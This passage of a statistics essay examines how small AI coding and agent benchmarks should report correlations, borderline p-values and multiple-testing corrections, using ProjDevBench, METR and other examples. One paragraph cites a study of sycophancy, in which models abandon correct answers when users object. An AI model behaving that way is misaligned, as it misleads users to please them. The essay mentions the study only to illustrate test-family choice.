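Some benchmarks are small because each task takes a lot of work to prepare. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on complete software projects, such as a train ticket system or an interpreter for a programming language. From about 2,800 problems on a platform used to teach computer science, it kept 20 that required a real project and had clear specifications and thorough tests. Each project receives a score from 0 to 100, with 80% based on automated tests and 20% on a code review.

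To see what makes a project difficult, they combined the scores of five models that ran in the same agent framework, Claude Code. They then compared these scores with the net number of lines changed and the number of files in the human reference solutions. We added the confidence intervals.

| Task feature | Spearman correlation with score | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | -0.34 | 0.14 | -0.69 to 0.13 |
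| Number of files | -0.32 | 0.17 | -0.68 to 0.15 |

The outcome is a score rather than a failure rate, so the negative correlations mean that projects with longer solutions tended to score lower. For lines changed, *z* is -0.355 and Bonett and Wright's standard error is 0.249. The interval on Fisher's scale is therefore -0.844 to 0.134, which converts back to correlations of -0.69 to 0.13.

Lu and colleagues conclude that static complexity has only a weak relationship with performance, unlike the number of tokens and turns that the agents used. "Weak" reasonably describes the correlation in these 20 projects, but the interval allows a much stronger relationship in similar projects. On LiveCodeBench, the best feature in the four-benchmark study had an R-squared of 0.32, equivalent to a correlation of 0.57. The ProjDevBench data are consistent with a correlation that strong and also with no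 correlation. To show that the relationship is weak, the researchers would need an equivalence test and many more projects.

The study was also unlikely to find a significant result. With 20 tasks, only correlations of about 0.44 or stronger are significant. If the true correlation were -0.34, we calculate that a study of this size would detect it about 30% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 66 tasks.

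The file-count result adds little independent evidence. The two features have a correlation of 0.75, and 12 of the 20 reference solutions have only one file, so the file count can't distinguish between those projects.

Lu and colleagues publish the values for every project, so we can check how much the result depends on any one of them. The reference solution for a file storage project averages 3,139 lines, yet the agents scored 98 on it. Without that project, the correlation for lines changed is -0.48 and the p-value is about 0.04. An introductory exercise called "A+B Problem" has a solution of about ten lines and a score of 99. If we leave out only that exercise, the correlation is -0.23 and the p-value is about 0.34. We see no good reason to exclude either project, but the conclusion could have been different if the benchmark's makers had made a single different choice.

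An appendix to the paper also lists a correlation of -0.72 between "problem complexity" and score. It doesn't explain how the researchers measured complexity, so readers can't tell why this correlation is so much stronger than the other two.

### Why significant results from few tasks exaggerate

An analyst with few tasks may still get a significant result, but it will probably overstate the correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and the benchmark has 22 tasks. On Fisher's scale, 0.2 is 0.88 standard errors from zero, so the power is about 14%. The smallest correlation that reaches significance with 22 tasks is 0.42. Any significant estimate is therefore at least twice the true value, and the average one is about 0.51.

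Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this average overestimate the exaggeration ratio and also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. When estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, a study with 80% power exaggerates by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%. In the example with 22 tasks, we calculate that only 1% to 2% of significant results would have the wrong sign. If the true correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.2, about a quarter would have the wrong sign, and every significant estimate would be at least eight times too large.

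Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015. But other research on births had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

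The calculation needs an assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that it should come from outside the study, because the calculation is meant to check the study's own estimate. For a benchmark, the assumed correlation could come from larger studies of similar tasks.

This exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If analysts reported every correlation they computed, the estimates would be close to the true value on average. That may be why Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use these calculations, since he prefers not to summarize results by significance.

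*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts the calculations as a teaching tool, but argues that researchers would do better to report the smallest effect that could have been significant, or an estimate corrected for selection. For a correlation, the smallest significant value is easier to work with because it doesn't require guessing the true correlation. An analyst who finds a significant correlation of 0.45 over 22 tasks can add that no correlation below 0.42 would have been significant. Readers can then see that the estimate only just passed the threshold and is probably too high.

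### How many tasks a correlation needs to settle

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, approached the problem without significance tests. They had noticed that correlations can change a lot as a sample grows. In one of their own online studies, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274.

Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated a population of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases each. Within each sample, they recalculated the correlation after every new case, starting from the 20th. They counted a correlation as stable from the point where it stayed within a chosen distance of the true value for the rest of the sample. For a true correlation of 0.2, 80% of the samples were stable to within 0.1 by 238 cases. They concluded that researchers should typically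 have close to 250 cases.

This number depends on how much precision the researcher wants. The same study found that 57 cases are enough if the estimate only has to be within 0.2 of the true value, but that keeping it within 0.1 in 95% of samples takes 446. Stronger correlations stabilize with fewer cases, and 65 are enough to meet the original standard when the true correlation is 0.7.

Schönbrodt later reported a bug in *corEvol*, the study's code repository, where he writes as nicebread. The code measured distances on the ordinary correlation scale instead of Fisher's scale. On Fisher's scale, the answer is about 260 cases whatever the true correlation. The original table is still correct for the ordinary scale, which he now considers the better choice.

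The criterion is also stricter than most benchmark analyses need. It requires the estimated correlation to stay close to the true value at every later sample size, but an analyst with a finished benchmark calculates it only once. We calculate that about 150 tasks give an 80% chance that a single estimate falls within 0.1 of a true correlation of 0.2.

Lakens is wary of all such rules of thumb, because people repeat them without the assumptions behind them. He would ask which values the analyst wants to tell apart. Someone who expects a correlation of 0.4, for example, might treat anything below 0.2 as too weak to support their theory and anything above 0.6 as too strong for it. A confidence interval about that wide requires roughly 70 tasks. He adds that ruling out values outside that range is a hypothesis test, so the analyst should plan for enough power to reject them.

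### The 14 tasks behind METR's 2025 trend

METR's time-horizon measurements led to a public argument about small numbers of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticized readers for drawing conclusions about AI timelines and national competition from the 14 METR tasks that take one to four hours.

In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks, but its estimated time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The post counted only six tasks in that range. Counting each task as one result, we calculate that zero successes in six is compatible with a true success rate of up to 46%.

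METR's published intervals already showed much of this uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who worked on the original METR paper replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of their list of ways people misinterpret time horizons.

Others defended the trend itself. One commenter argued that it rested on six years of earlier models and similar trends in other data sets, as well as these few tasks. Another had recalculated the horizons using only tasks of similar length, instead of fitting one curve to tasks of all lengths. The intervals were somewhat wider, but the overall trend was similar. Time horizons had grown so much over the years that even an error of 75% to 150% in one estimate hardly changed the trend line.

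A critic answered that the older data revealed little about the latest models, and that people wanted to know the recent trend. The evidence for rapid growth over several years was still strong, because a modest error in the latest points barely changes the slope of a long trend line. But 14 tasks were too few to show whether growth had sped up in 2025 or which of two similar models was ahead.

### Current advice for small benchmarks

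*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations and real benchmark results to test statistical methods for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The resulting software, evalstats, emphasizes confidence intervals and effect sizes over p-values. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. Fifteen tasks would also be a sensible minimum for correlations, because at that sample size only correlations above 0.51 can be significant.

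Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. In simulations, most bootstrap methods produced intervals that were too narrow. For paired pass/fail data, none of the bootstrap methods produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should have, even with 100 items. The simulations covered average scores and differences between models, not correlations with task features, so the advice may not apply exactly to those correlations. Still, an analyst with 30 tasks has reason to prefer Fisher's interval, or at least to compare it with the bootstrap one.

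Arawjo also warns about using a language model as a judge, as many evaluations now do. Researchers often justify this by showing that the judge mostly agrees with people, but Arawjo found that statistical tests on the judge's scores can give many false positives even when agreement is high, because the remaining errors may follow a pattern. This could affect ProjDevBench, where a language model does part of the code review. If it marked large projects more harshly or more leniently than people would, some of the correlation with length would come from the judge. Researchers can correct for this bias using human scores for a random sample of the submissions.

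When researchers can't get more tasks, Lakens recommends reporting the smallest effect that could have been statistically significant, the width of the confidence interval, and the effects that the study had a good chance of detecting. For ProjDevBench, this would mean stating that a study of 20 projects can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger.

He also notes that a small data set can be useful if it is later combined with others. To combine correlations, an analyst can convert each benchmark's correlation to Fisher's *z*, average the values with weights of *n* − 3, and convert the result back. With four benchmarks of 22 tasks each, the average *z* would have a standard error of 1/√76, or 0.115, the same as for one benchmark of 79 tasks. The tasks have to be similar enough for an average to make sense. The analyst also needs the correlations from every benchmark, because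 averaging only the significant ones would exaggerate the relationship, just as each of them does.

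## How to read a p-value of 0.07 or 0.09

Sharifloo and colleagues write that the "borderline p-values" on BCB-Hard suggest "weak but potentially meaningful associations", while noting that none reaches the conventional threshold. Later on the same page, they group BCB-Hard with HumanEval and MBPP as benchmarks where failure has "only a weak association" with complexity. In the caption to their plot, they write that these three benchmarks show no correlation. A reader could conclude that complexity may matter on BCB-Hard, matters a little, or doesn't matter.

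The p-values can't show which of these descriptions is correct. A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if there were no relation, so 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance of no relation. Even teachers of statistics make this kind of mistake. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey in which psychologists judged six statements about a p-value of 0.01. All six were false, but only 6 of the 30 respondents who taught statistics marked them all as false.

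The BCB-Hard regressions may have used far fewer than 148 tasks, but most of what follows depends on the p-value, not the number of tasks.

### Why 0.04 and 0.08 are nearly the same evidence

Suppose two analysts each study a benchmark of 22 tasks. One finds a correlation of 0.44 with a p-value of 0.04, and the other finds a correlation of 0.38 with a p-value of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.73 for the first and from -0.05 to 0.69 for the second. Only the first result is significant, yet the two intervals cover almost the same correlations.

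The two correlations are about 2.05 and 1.75 standard errors from zero. On this scale, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41, so the gap of 0.30 is only about 0.2 standard errors of the difference. A test of whether the two correlations differ would have a p-value of about 0.83.

P-values also vary a great deal from one sample to the next. If the second analyst repeated the study many times, each with 22 new tasks of the same kind, and the true effect equaled the first estimate, the new estimates would scatter around 1.75 standard errors from zero. An estimate needs to reach 1.96 to be significant, which we calculate would happen in about 42% of repeats. A tenth of the repeats would have a p-value below about 0.002, and another tenth above about 0.6.

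The true effect is unlikely to equal the estimate. If it were half as large as the estimate, only about 14% of repeats would be significant. *Trap of trends to statistical significance* (Wood, Freemantle and colleagues, 2014) treats the true effect as uncertain, with the first study's estimate at the centre of the plausible range. By our arithmetic, this method gives a repeat about a 44% chance of being significant after a first p-value of 0.08. The paper reports a 50% chance after a p-value of 0.05, and a one-in-six chance that a repeat fails to reach significance after a p-value of 0.001.

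### How strongly 0.08 can favour a relation

To see how much a p-value of 0.08 supports a relation, an analyst has to ask how often such values occur when a relation exists as well as when it doesn't. The ratio of the two is a Bayes factor. It normally depends on how strong the relation would be, which nobody knows. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, found a limit that holds for a wide range of possible relations. The Bayes factor for no relation over a relation is at least

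−*e* × *p* × ln(*p*),

where *e* is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For a p-value of 0.08, this is 2.718 × 0.08 × 2.526, or 0.549. The data can therefore favour a relation by at most 1/0.549, or about 1.8 to one.

If there is no relation, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so their distribution is a flat curve of height 1. If there is a relation, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues represent this with curves of height *c* × *p*^(*c* − 1), where *c* is between 0 and 1 and a lower *c* puts more of the p-values near zero. They then choose the *c* that makes the observed p-value most likely, which is *c* = −1/ln(*p*). For a p-value of 0.08, *c* is 0.40 and the curve's height is 1.82, so no curve in the family makes that p-value more than 1.82 times as likely as it is with no relation.

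The ratio is low because a strong relation usually produces p-values far below 0.08, while a very weak one produces values near 0.08 only slightly more often than chance alone would.

| P-value | Chance that an exact repeat is significant, if the true effect equals the estimate | Most the data can favour a relation | Lowest probability of no relation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% | 13.9 to 1 | 7% |
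| 0.01 | 73% | 8.0 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.04 | 54% | 2.9 to 1 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 0.07 | 44% | 2.0 to 1 | 34% |
| 0.08 | 42% | 1.8 to 1 | 35% |
| 0.09 | 40% | 1.7 to 1 | 37% |

The last column applies to an analyst who, before seeing the data, thought a relation was as likely as no relation. If they had instead given solution length a 20% chance of being related to failure, a p-value of 0.08 could raise that chance to at most 31%.

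The limit assumes that the p-value is valid, meaning that every value is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Picking the smallest of several p-values breaks this assumption. The limit also requires that the p-value is below 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and that p-values concentrate near zero in a regular way when a relation exists. Sellke and colleagues show that this last condition holds for far more than their family of curves. They also compare the limit with one for normally distributed data, where the possible effects are symmetrical around zero and larger effects are never more probable than smaller ones. The two limits are almost identical at a p-value of 0.05.

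Someone who knew the likely strength or direction of a relation in advance could get a higher ratio. If every real relation had exactly the strength observed, we calculate that a p-value of 0.08 would favour a relation over no relation by about 2.3 to one, or 4.6 to one if the direction were also known. These figures are upper limits, because nobody predicts a correlation that precisely.

The remaining assumption is that "no relation" is a serious possibility. Sellke and colleagues accept that effects are rarely exactly zero, and use zero to approximate a narrow range around it, up to a quarter of a standard error on each side. With 148 tasks, that range covers correlations between about -0.02 and 0.02. McShane and colleagues think effects in the social and biomedical sciences are rarely zero, and therefore find comparing the data with zero uninteresting, whatever the method.

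### "A trend towards significance"

Researchers have described results that narrowly miss significance in many ways. StatsChat's *Verging on a borderline trend* (2014) reproduces part of a list of these descriptions that the statistician Matthew Hankins collected from published papers, including "a certain trend toward significance (p=0.08)" and "a clear, strong trend (p=0.09)".

Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, searched the full text of those trials for 505 such phrases, using Hankins's list. They found that 49,134 trials (8.65%) contained at least one, and this share stayed stable from 1990 to 2020. The most common phrase was "marginally significant", in 7,735 trials. In a random sample, they found 11,926 p-values that followed these phrases. The median was 0.06, and 68% were between 0.05 and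 0.15.

The 8.65% is a rough figure. The search missed any wording that wasn't on the list, and some of the phrases, such as "all but significant", often accompanied p-values outside that range. The figure is also a share of all trials, so it doesn't show how often researchers use such phrases when they get a near miss.

More data can raise a p-value of 0.08, although the word "trend" implies that it was falling and would have crossed the threshold. Wood and colleagues calculated that it rises 39% of the time with 10% more data, 35% of the time with 20% more, and 23% of the time with twice the data. These percentages depend only on the first p-value and the relative amount of new data, so adding 15 tasks to a benchmark of 148 would raise a p-value of 0.08 about two times in five.

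Extra data is more likely to lower a p-value of 0.08 than to bring it below 0.05. With 20% more data, it stays above 0.05 more than half the time.

A result just inside the threshold is about as fragile as one just outside it. If the first p-value is exactly 0.05, doubling the data makes the result non-significant 21% of the time, but researchers don't describe such results as trending towards non-significance. Wood and colleagues object to wording that claims a direction the data don't show, but they don't want readers to dismiss near misses, some of which are "interesting hints".

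### Adding tasks until the p-value falls

If an analyst adds tasks and tests again because the first p-value was 0.08, the usual p-value from the second test is not valid. The added tasks still give a better estimate.

Suppose the feature is unrelated to failure. The analyst tests 100 tasks, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise adds 100 more and tests all 200. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the second test gives the analyst another chance to get one, so the overall rate is about 8%. The rate rises to about 14% with up to five tests, one after each batch of 100, and to about 19% with up to ten. An analyst who could keep adding tasks forever would eventually get a significant result.

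The problem is worse for someone who already has a p-value of 0.08. If the feature has no relation to failure, doubling the number of tasks and testing them all together still gives a significant result about 15% of the time, because the combined data include a first batch that was already close to significant. Adding models until the p-value falls has the same flaw, but the effect is usually smaller because the tasks stay the same and new models tend to fail many of the same ones.

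Planned sequential testing avoids the problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. With two tests on equal batches, a threshold of 0.029 for each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Another common plan uses about 0.005 for the first test and 0.048 for the second. This makes an early stop unlikely unless the relation is strong, but keeps the final threshold close to the usual 0.05.

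This approach suits benchmarks where the tasks already exist and the model runs are expensive. The analyst can put the tasks in random order, run the models on the first half, and pay for the second half only if the first test is inconclusive. Random order matters because the relation under study would change if the second half had easier or longer tasks. The main drawback is that a final p-value of 0.04 may not be low enough to count as significant, as it wouldn't be under the first plan.

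An analyst who didn't plan ahead can still test the new tasks separately. The p-value from that test is valid because it doesn't use the first batch. For an 80% chance of significance, the new batch would need to be about 2.6 times as large as the first, even if the first estimate was right. The analyst can also report an estimate from all the tasks together, as long as they explain why they added more. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose "all data collection decisions," which include the decision to add tasks.

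### The dispute over thresholds

Statisticians disagree about whether p-values of 0.08 and 0.04 should lead to different conclusions. Some favor keeping a threshold because a rule fixed beforehand stops researchers from deciding afterwards what counts as a finding. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* partly supports this view. It calls p-values and significance tests "important tools that should not be abandoned" and considers thresholds helpful when someone has to act. But it does not defend 0.05 for every purpose, and says a threshold should reflect the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision.

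McShane and colleagues reply that p-values are less objective than they look, because different tests of the same data give different values. The correlation methods compared on the ten invented tasks gave p-values of 0.02, 0.046 and 0.44.

A second group would keep a threshold but lower it. In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and would call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argue that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence by the standard of Bayes factors. They also cite a large project that repeated psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 23 of 47 were significant again, compared with 11 of 45 findings with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05.

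In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) agree that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but they reject a threshold of 0.005 as equally arbitrary. They suspect that the lower replication rate is partly due to researchers adjusting their analyses until the p-value fell below 0.05. They also note that the difference between the two rates has a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. The stricter threshold needs samples about 70% larger for the same power, so a benchmark would need about 142 tasks instead of 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3.

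Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a threshold for each study before collecting data, and explain the choice. The threshold could be above or below 0.05, depending on how much harm each kind of error would do. For example, an analyst screening easy-to-measure features for a larger follow-up study might accept 0.10, because a false positive would do little harm and the follow-up would probably expose it. If the analyst chose 0.10 only after seeing a p-value of 0.08, the threshold would no longer limit the false positive rate to 10%.

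A fourth group wants to stop dividing results at any threshold. McShane and colleagues would treat the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside earlier findings, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. They would welcome a paper that reports weak evidence for an interesting finding and admits that the data remain consistent with no effect. They think checking whether a confidence interval contains zero just brings the threshold back. Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and McShane published a similar argument in *Nature* in 2019, which more than 800 researchers signed, according to Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019).

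The American Statistical Association has published documents on both sides. In its 2016 statement, Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that scientific conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and that a value near 0.05 is weak evidence by itself. The drafting group debated the last point at some length. The association's *Editorial Calls Time on ‘Statistically Significant’ in Research* (2021) reports that Wasserstein and Lazar went further in a 2019 editorial with Allen Schirm, calling for an end to the term "statistically significant". The association's president set up the task force in 2019 out of concern that readers would mistake the editorial for official policy.

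The four positions lead to different reports of the BCB-Hard result:

| Position | Report of p-values of 0.07 to 0.09 |
|---|---|
| Keep 0.05 | Not significant, with no "borderline" category |
| Lower the threshold to 0.005 | Not significant, and too weak even for "suggestive" |
| Justify a threshold for each study | Depends on the threshold chosen beforehand: both features pass at 0.10 and neither passes at 0.05 |
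| Stop dividing results | No label, but an estimate, an interval and the p-value, weighed with other evidence |

For the fourth group, the other evidence would include the clear relation on LiveCodeBench, which makes a relation on BCB-Hard more plausible. It would also include BCB-Hard's vague instructions and overly specific tests, which can make models fail for reasons unrelated to complexity.

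The choice of position changes the label far more than it changes the strength of the evidence. Sharifloo and colleagues didn't have to make a decision based on BCB-Hard, so they had little need to classify the result as significant or not. A benchmark maker deciding whether to fund a follow-up study would have more use for a threshold.

### Two ways to report the BCB-Hard result

"Borderline" describes how close a p-value is to 0.05, and "potentially meaningful" could describe almost any correlation. A better report would give the estimate and its uncertainty. The two versions below assume that the regressions used 22 tasks, which would fit the published figures, and that more complex solutions went with more failures, since R-squared doesn't show the direction of a relation. The first keeps the threshold:

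> We tested each feature at a threshold of 0.05. On BCB-Hard (22 tasks), neither solution length nor nesting depth was statistically significantly related to the failure rate (p = 0.07 to 0.09). The correlations were about 0.38, with 95% confidence intervals from about -0.05 to 0.69, so we can't tell from these data whether either feature matters. These were 2 of the 24 regressions we ran.

The second does without it:

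> On 22 BCB-Hard tasks, models tended to fail more often when the solution was longer or more deeply nested. The correlations were about 0.38, but the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative relation to a strong positive one (95% confidence intervals from about -0.05 to 0.69, p = 0.07 to 0.09). We consider this weak evidence of a relation. We ran 24 such regressions and list all the results in the appendix.

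Both versions mention the 24 regressions because a p-value of 0.08 is much less surprising as one of 24 results than as the only one.

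## Testing many features at once

Anyone who tests enough features that are unrelated to failure will probably find one that looks promising by chance. Sharifloo and colleagues tested six features on four benchmarks with two methods, giving up to 48 p-values. They mention no correction for multiple testing.

If a feature has no relation to failure, its p-value still falls below 0.09 in 9% of samples. With six such features and independent tests, the chance that all six p-values stay above 0.09 is 0.91⁶, or 57%, so the chance that at least one falls below 0.09 is 43%.

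| Independent tests of unrelated features | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Chance of at least one below 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 6 (one benchmark) | 26% | 43% |
| 18 (all benchmarks except LiveCodeBench) | 60% | 82% |
| 24 (all four benchmarks) | 71% | 90% |

BCB-Hard had two p-values in this range, one for solution length and one for nesting depth. In six independent tests, two or more p-values would fall below 0.09 by chance only about 10% of the time. But length and nesting depth probably overlap, because a longer program has more room for nesting. If so, when one correlates with failure by chance, the other will usually correlate similarly, so the second p-value adds little evidence.

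Overlap also makes a study less likely to have any false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, which is less than the 26% expected from independent tests but almost four times the intended 5%. Each model takes part in three of the six comparisons, so false positives tend to occur together.

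### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A family of tests is a set of tests across which an analyst chooses to limit false positives. Analysts usually try to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for six features it is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to no more than about 5%, the sum of the six individual risks, however much the tests overlap. Multiplying each p-value by six and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same result. The correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, but *Etymologia* (2015) credits it to Olive Jean Dunn.

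Holm's method also limits the family-wise error rate, and it sometimes accepts results that Bonferroni rejects:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain, and continue in this way.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

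To see why the thresholds can safely rise, suppose that four of six features are unrelated to failure. The method can accept at most the two related features before it accepts any of these four, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four p-values falls that low is at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the significant results:

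1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold of 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

An analyst who finds 20 significant features this way should expect roughly one to be a false positive. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with some kinds of positive correlation.

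*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* uses ten invented p-values as an example. We applied all three methods to them. The table shows the five smallest, since the others are all above 0.1.

| P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
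| 0.03 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.095 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Without correction, four results are significant. Bonferroni keeps two, and the other methods keep three.

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg differ more when many results in the family are significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Six of them relate a new score called Recovery to existing benchmarks. Three of these six were significant before correction. All three survived Benjamini-Hochberg, and none survived Holm. At least 28 of the 36 correlations passed Benjamini-Hochberg, so the threshold for the weakest of them was at least 0.05 × 28/36, or 0.039. Recovery's correlations passed partly because many other correlations were strong. This is acceptable for a reader who cares about the whole list of results, but it gives less protection against false positives to someone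 who cares only about Recovery.

In the four-benchmark study, the LiveCodeBench results remain significant after any of these corrections. Even if all 48 tests are treated as one family, Bonferroni raises a p-value of 0.000001 only to 0.000048. On BCB-Hard, correcting for just that benchmark's six features raises a p-value of 0.07 to 0.07 × 6 = 0.42 under both Bonferroni and Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg gives at most 0.27, because it also uses the second p-value, which is near 0.09.

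The BCB-Hard results were not significant even before correction, so the correction mainly affects how strongly they suggest a relation. By the method of Sellke and colleagues, a p-value of 0.07 from a single planned test favours a relation by at most 2.0 to one. If 0.07 is instead the smallest of six independent p-values, the exact adjusted value is 1 − 0.93⁶, or 0.35. The limit then falls to about 1.0 to one, so the smallest p-value would be no evidence that any of the six features matters.

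### Deciding which tests belong together

All these methods depend on the size of the family, which the analyst has to choose. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, argues that the family should include every comparison the analyst made, even unreported ones. In a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Chandrahas examined the eight gaps between neighbouring models but corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps were not significant.

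The choice can decide the result when p-values are close to the threshold. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools such as calendars and databases. When a model both passed and failed the same task, its successful runs tended to stay closer to the set of tools that most successful runs used. Lee then looked for task properties that predict the size of this difference. It was larger for shorter tasks (p = 0.038) and for tasks with fewer distinct tools (p = 0.014).

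The paper mentions no correction for these tests, so we applied Holm's method. If only these two tests are corrected together, both remain significant, since 0.014 is below its threshold of 0.025 and 0.038 is below 0.05. But the paper has three other task-level tests, which examine how similar the successful runs on a task are to each other. Their p-values are 0.92, 0.99 and less than 0.01. If all five tests are corrected together, the smallest p-value passes, but 0.014 misses the next threshold of 0.0125 (0.05/4). Holm's method stops at the first failure, so 0.038 isn't significant either. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, 0.014 is significant among the five because it is below 0.02, but 0.038 is above its threshold of 0.03.

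The family of two and the family of five are both defensible. The two tests address a separate question, but any of the five could have become a finding about what kinds of tasks matter. Lee's main result has a p-value below 0.0001 and doesn't depend on this choice.

The same problem arises in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), which studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. The paper reports that moving a formatting instruction had opposite effects on two models (p = 0.0059). With Holm's method, this result is significant when corrected for the six main tests, but not for the 13 tests from the same experiment or for all 41 tests in the paper.

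Gupta and colleagues prefer the family of six tests because the widest family includes repeated tests and control checks, which are not new claims. Their argument is reasonable, and readers who disagree can use the other two results. The six tests leave out one timing comparison that was not significant, but we checked that including it would not change the conclusion.

A practical rule is to include every test that could have supplied the main finding if it had been significant. For a claim that complexity matters on BCB-Hard, this means tests of at least the six features, with both methods if the analyst would have reported whichever one was significant. For a claim that complexity matters on at least one benchmark, it means the tests on all four benchmarks. The choice is much more convincing if the analyst makes it before seeing the p-values.

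### Correcting for features that overlap

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which every feature adds a separate risk of a false positive. If an analyst tested six copies of the same feature, Bonferroni would multiply the p-value by six even though there was only one real test. Complexity features fall between these two cases, since long programs tend to have more branches and function calls.

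Peter Westfall and Stanley Young extended the permutation test for one feature to measure the overlap from the data. The analyst again shuffles the failure rates among the tasks but keeps each task's feature values together. This removes any relation between the features and failure while preserving the relations between features. After each shuffle, the analyst computes every feature's correlation with the failure rates and records only the one furthest from zero. To get a feature's adjusted p-value, they count how many of the recorded correlations are at least as far from zero as that feature's real correlation, then convert the count to a p-value as before.

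An unrelated feature can produce a false positive only if its correlation exceeds the largest correlation that usually arises by chance among all the features tested. If the features overlap, the largest chance correlation among six is usually only slightly higher than that of a single feature, so the correction is small.

We calculated how much this helps when the smallest of six p-values is 0.07, assuming normally distributed test statistics and the same correlation between every pair of features.

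| Correlation between features | Adjusted p-value | Threshold for an unadjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.0085 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| 1 (identical features) | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni gives an adjusted p-value of 0.42 and a per-test threshold of 0.0083 in every row. Accounting for correlation between features gains little when they are moderately correlated. Even if the six complexity features were almost interchangeable, the adjusted p-value on BCB-Hard would be about 0.15.

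Recording the largest correlation works well when all the features are measured on the same tasks and have few ties. It works less well for a feature such as recursion, which most solutions don't use, or for a family of tests that covers benchmarks of different sizes. A correlation of 0.2 is easier to reach by chance on BCB-Hard's 148 tasks than on MBPP's 378. In these cases, the analyst can instead record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, and should shuffle each benchmark separately.

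*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of the smallest-p-value version. A study that tested many foods reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with a p-value of 0.0034. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one food had a p-value that small about 28% of the time.

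### What correction costs in tasks

A stricter threshold requires more tasks for the same power. With six features, the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 corresponds to an estimate 2.64 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. For a true correlation of 0.3, which is 0.310 on Fisher's scale, 80% power then takes

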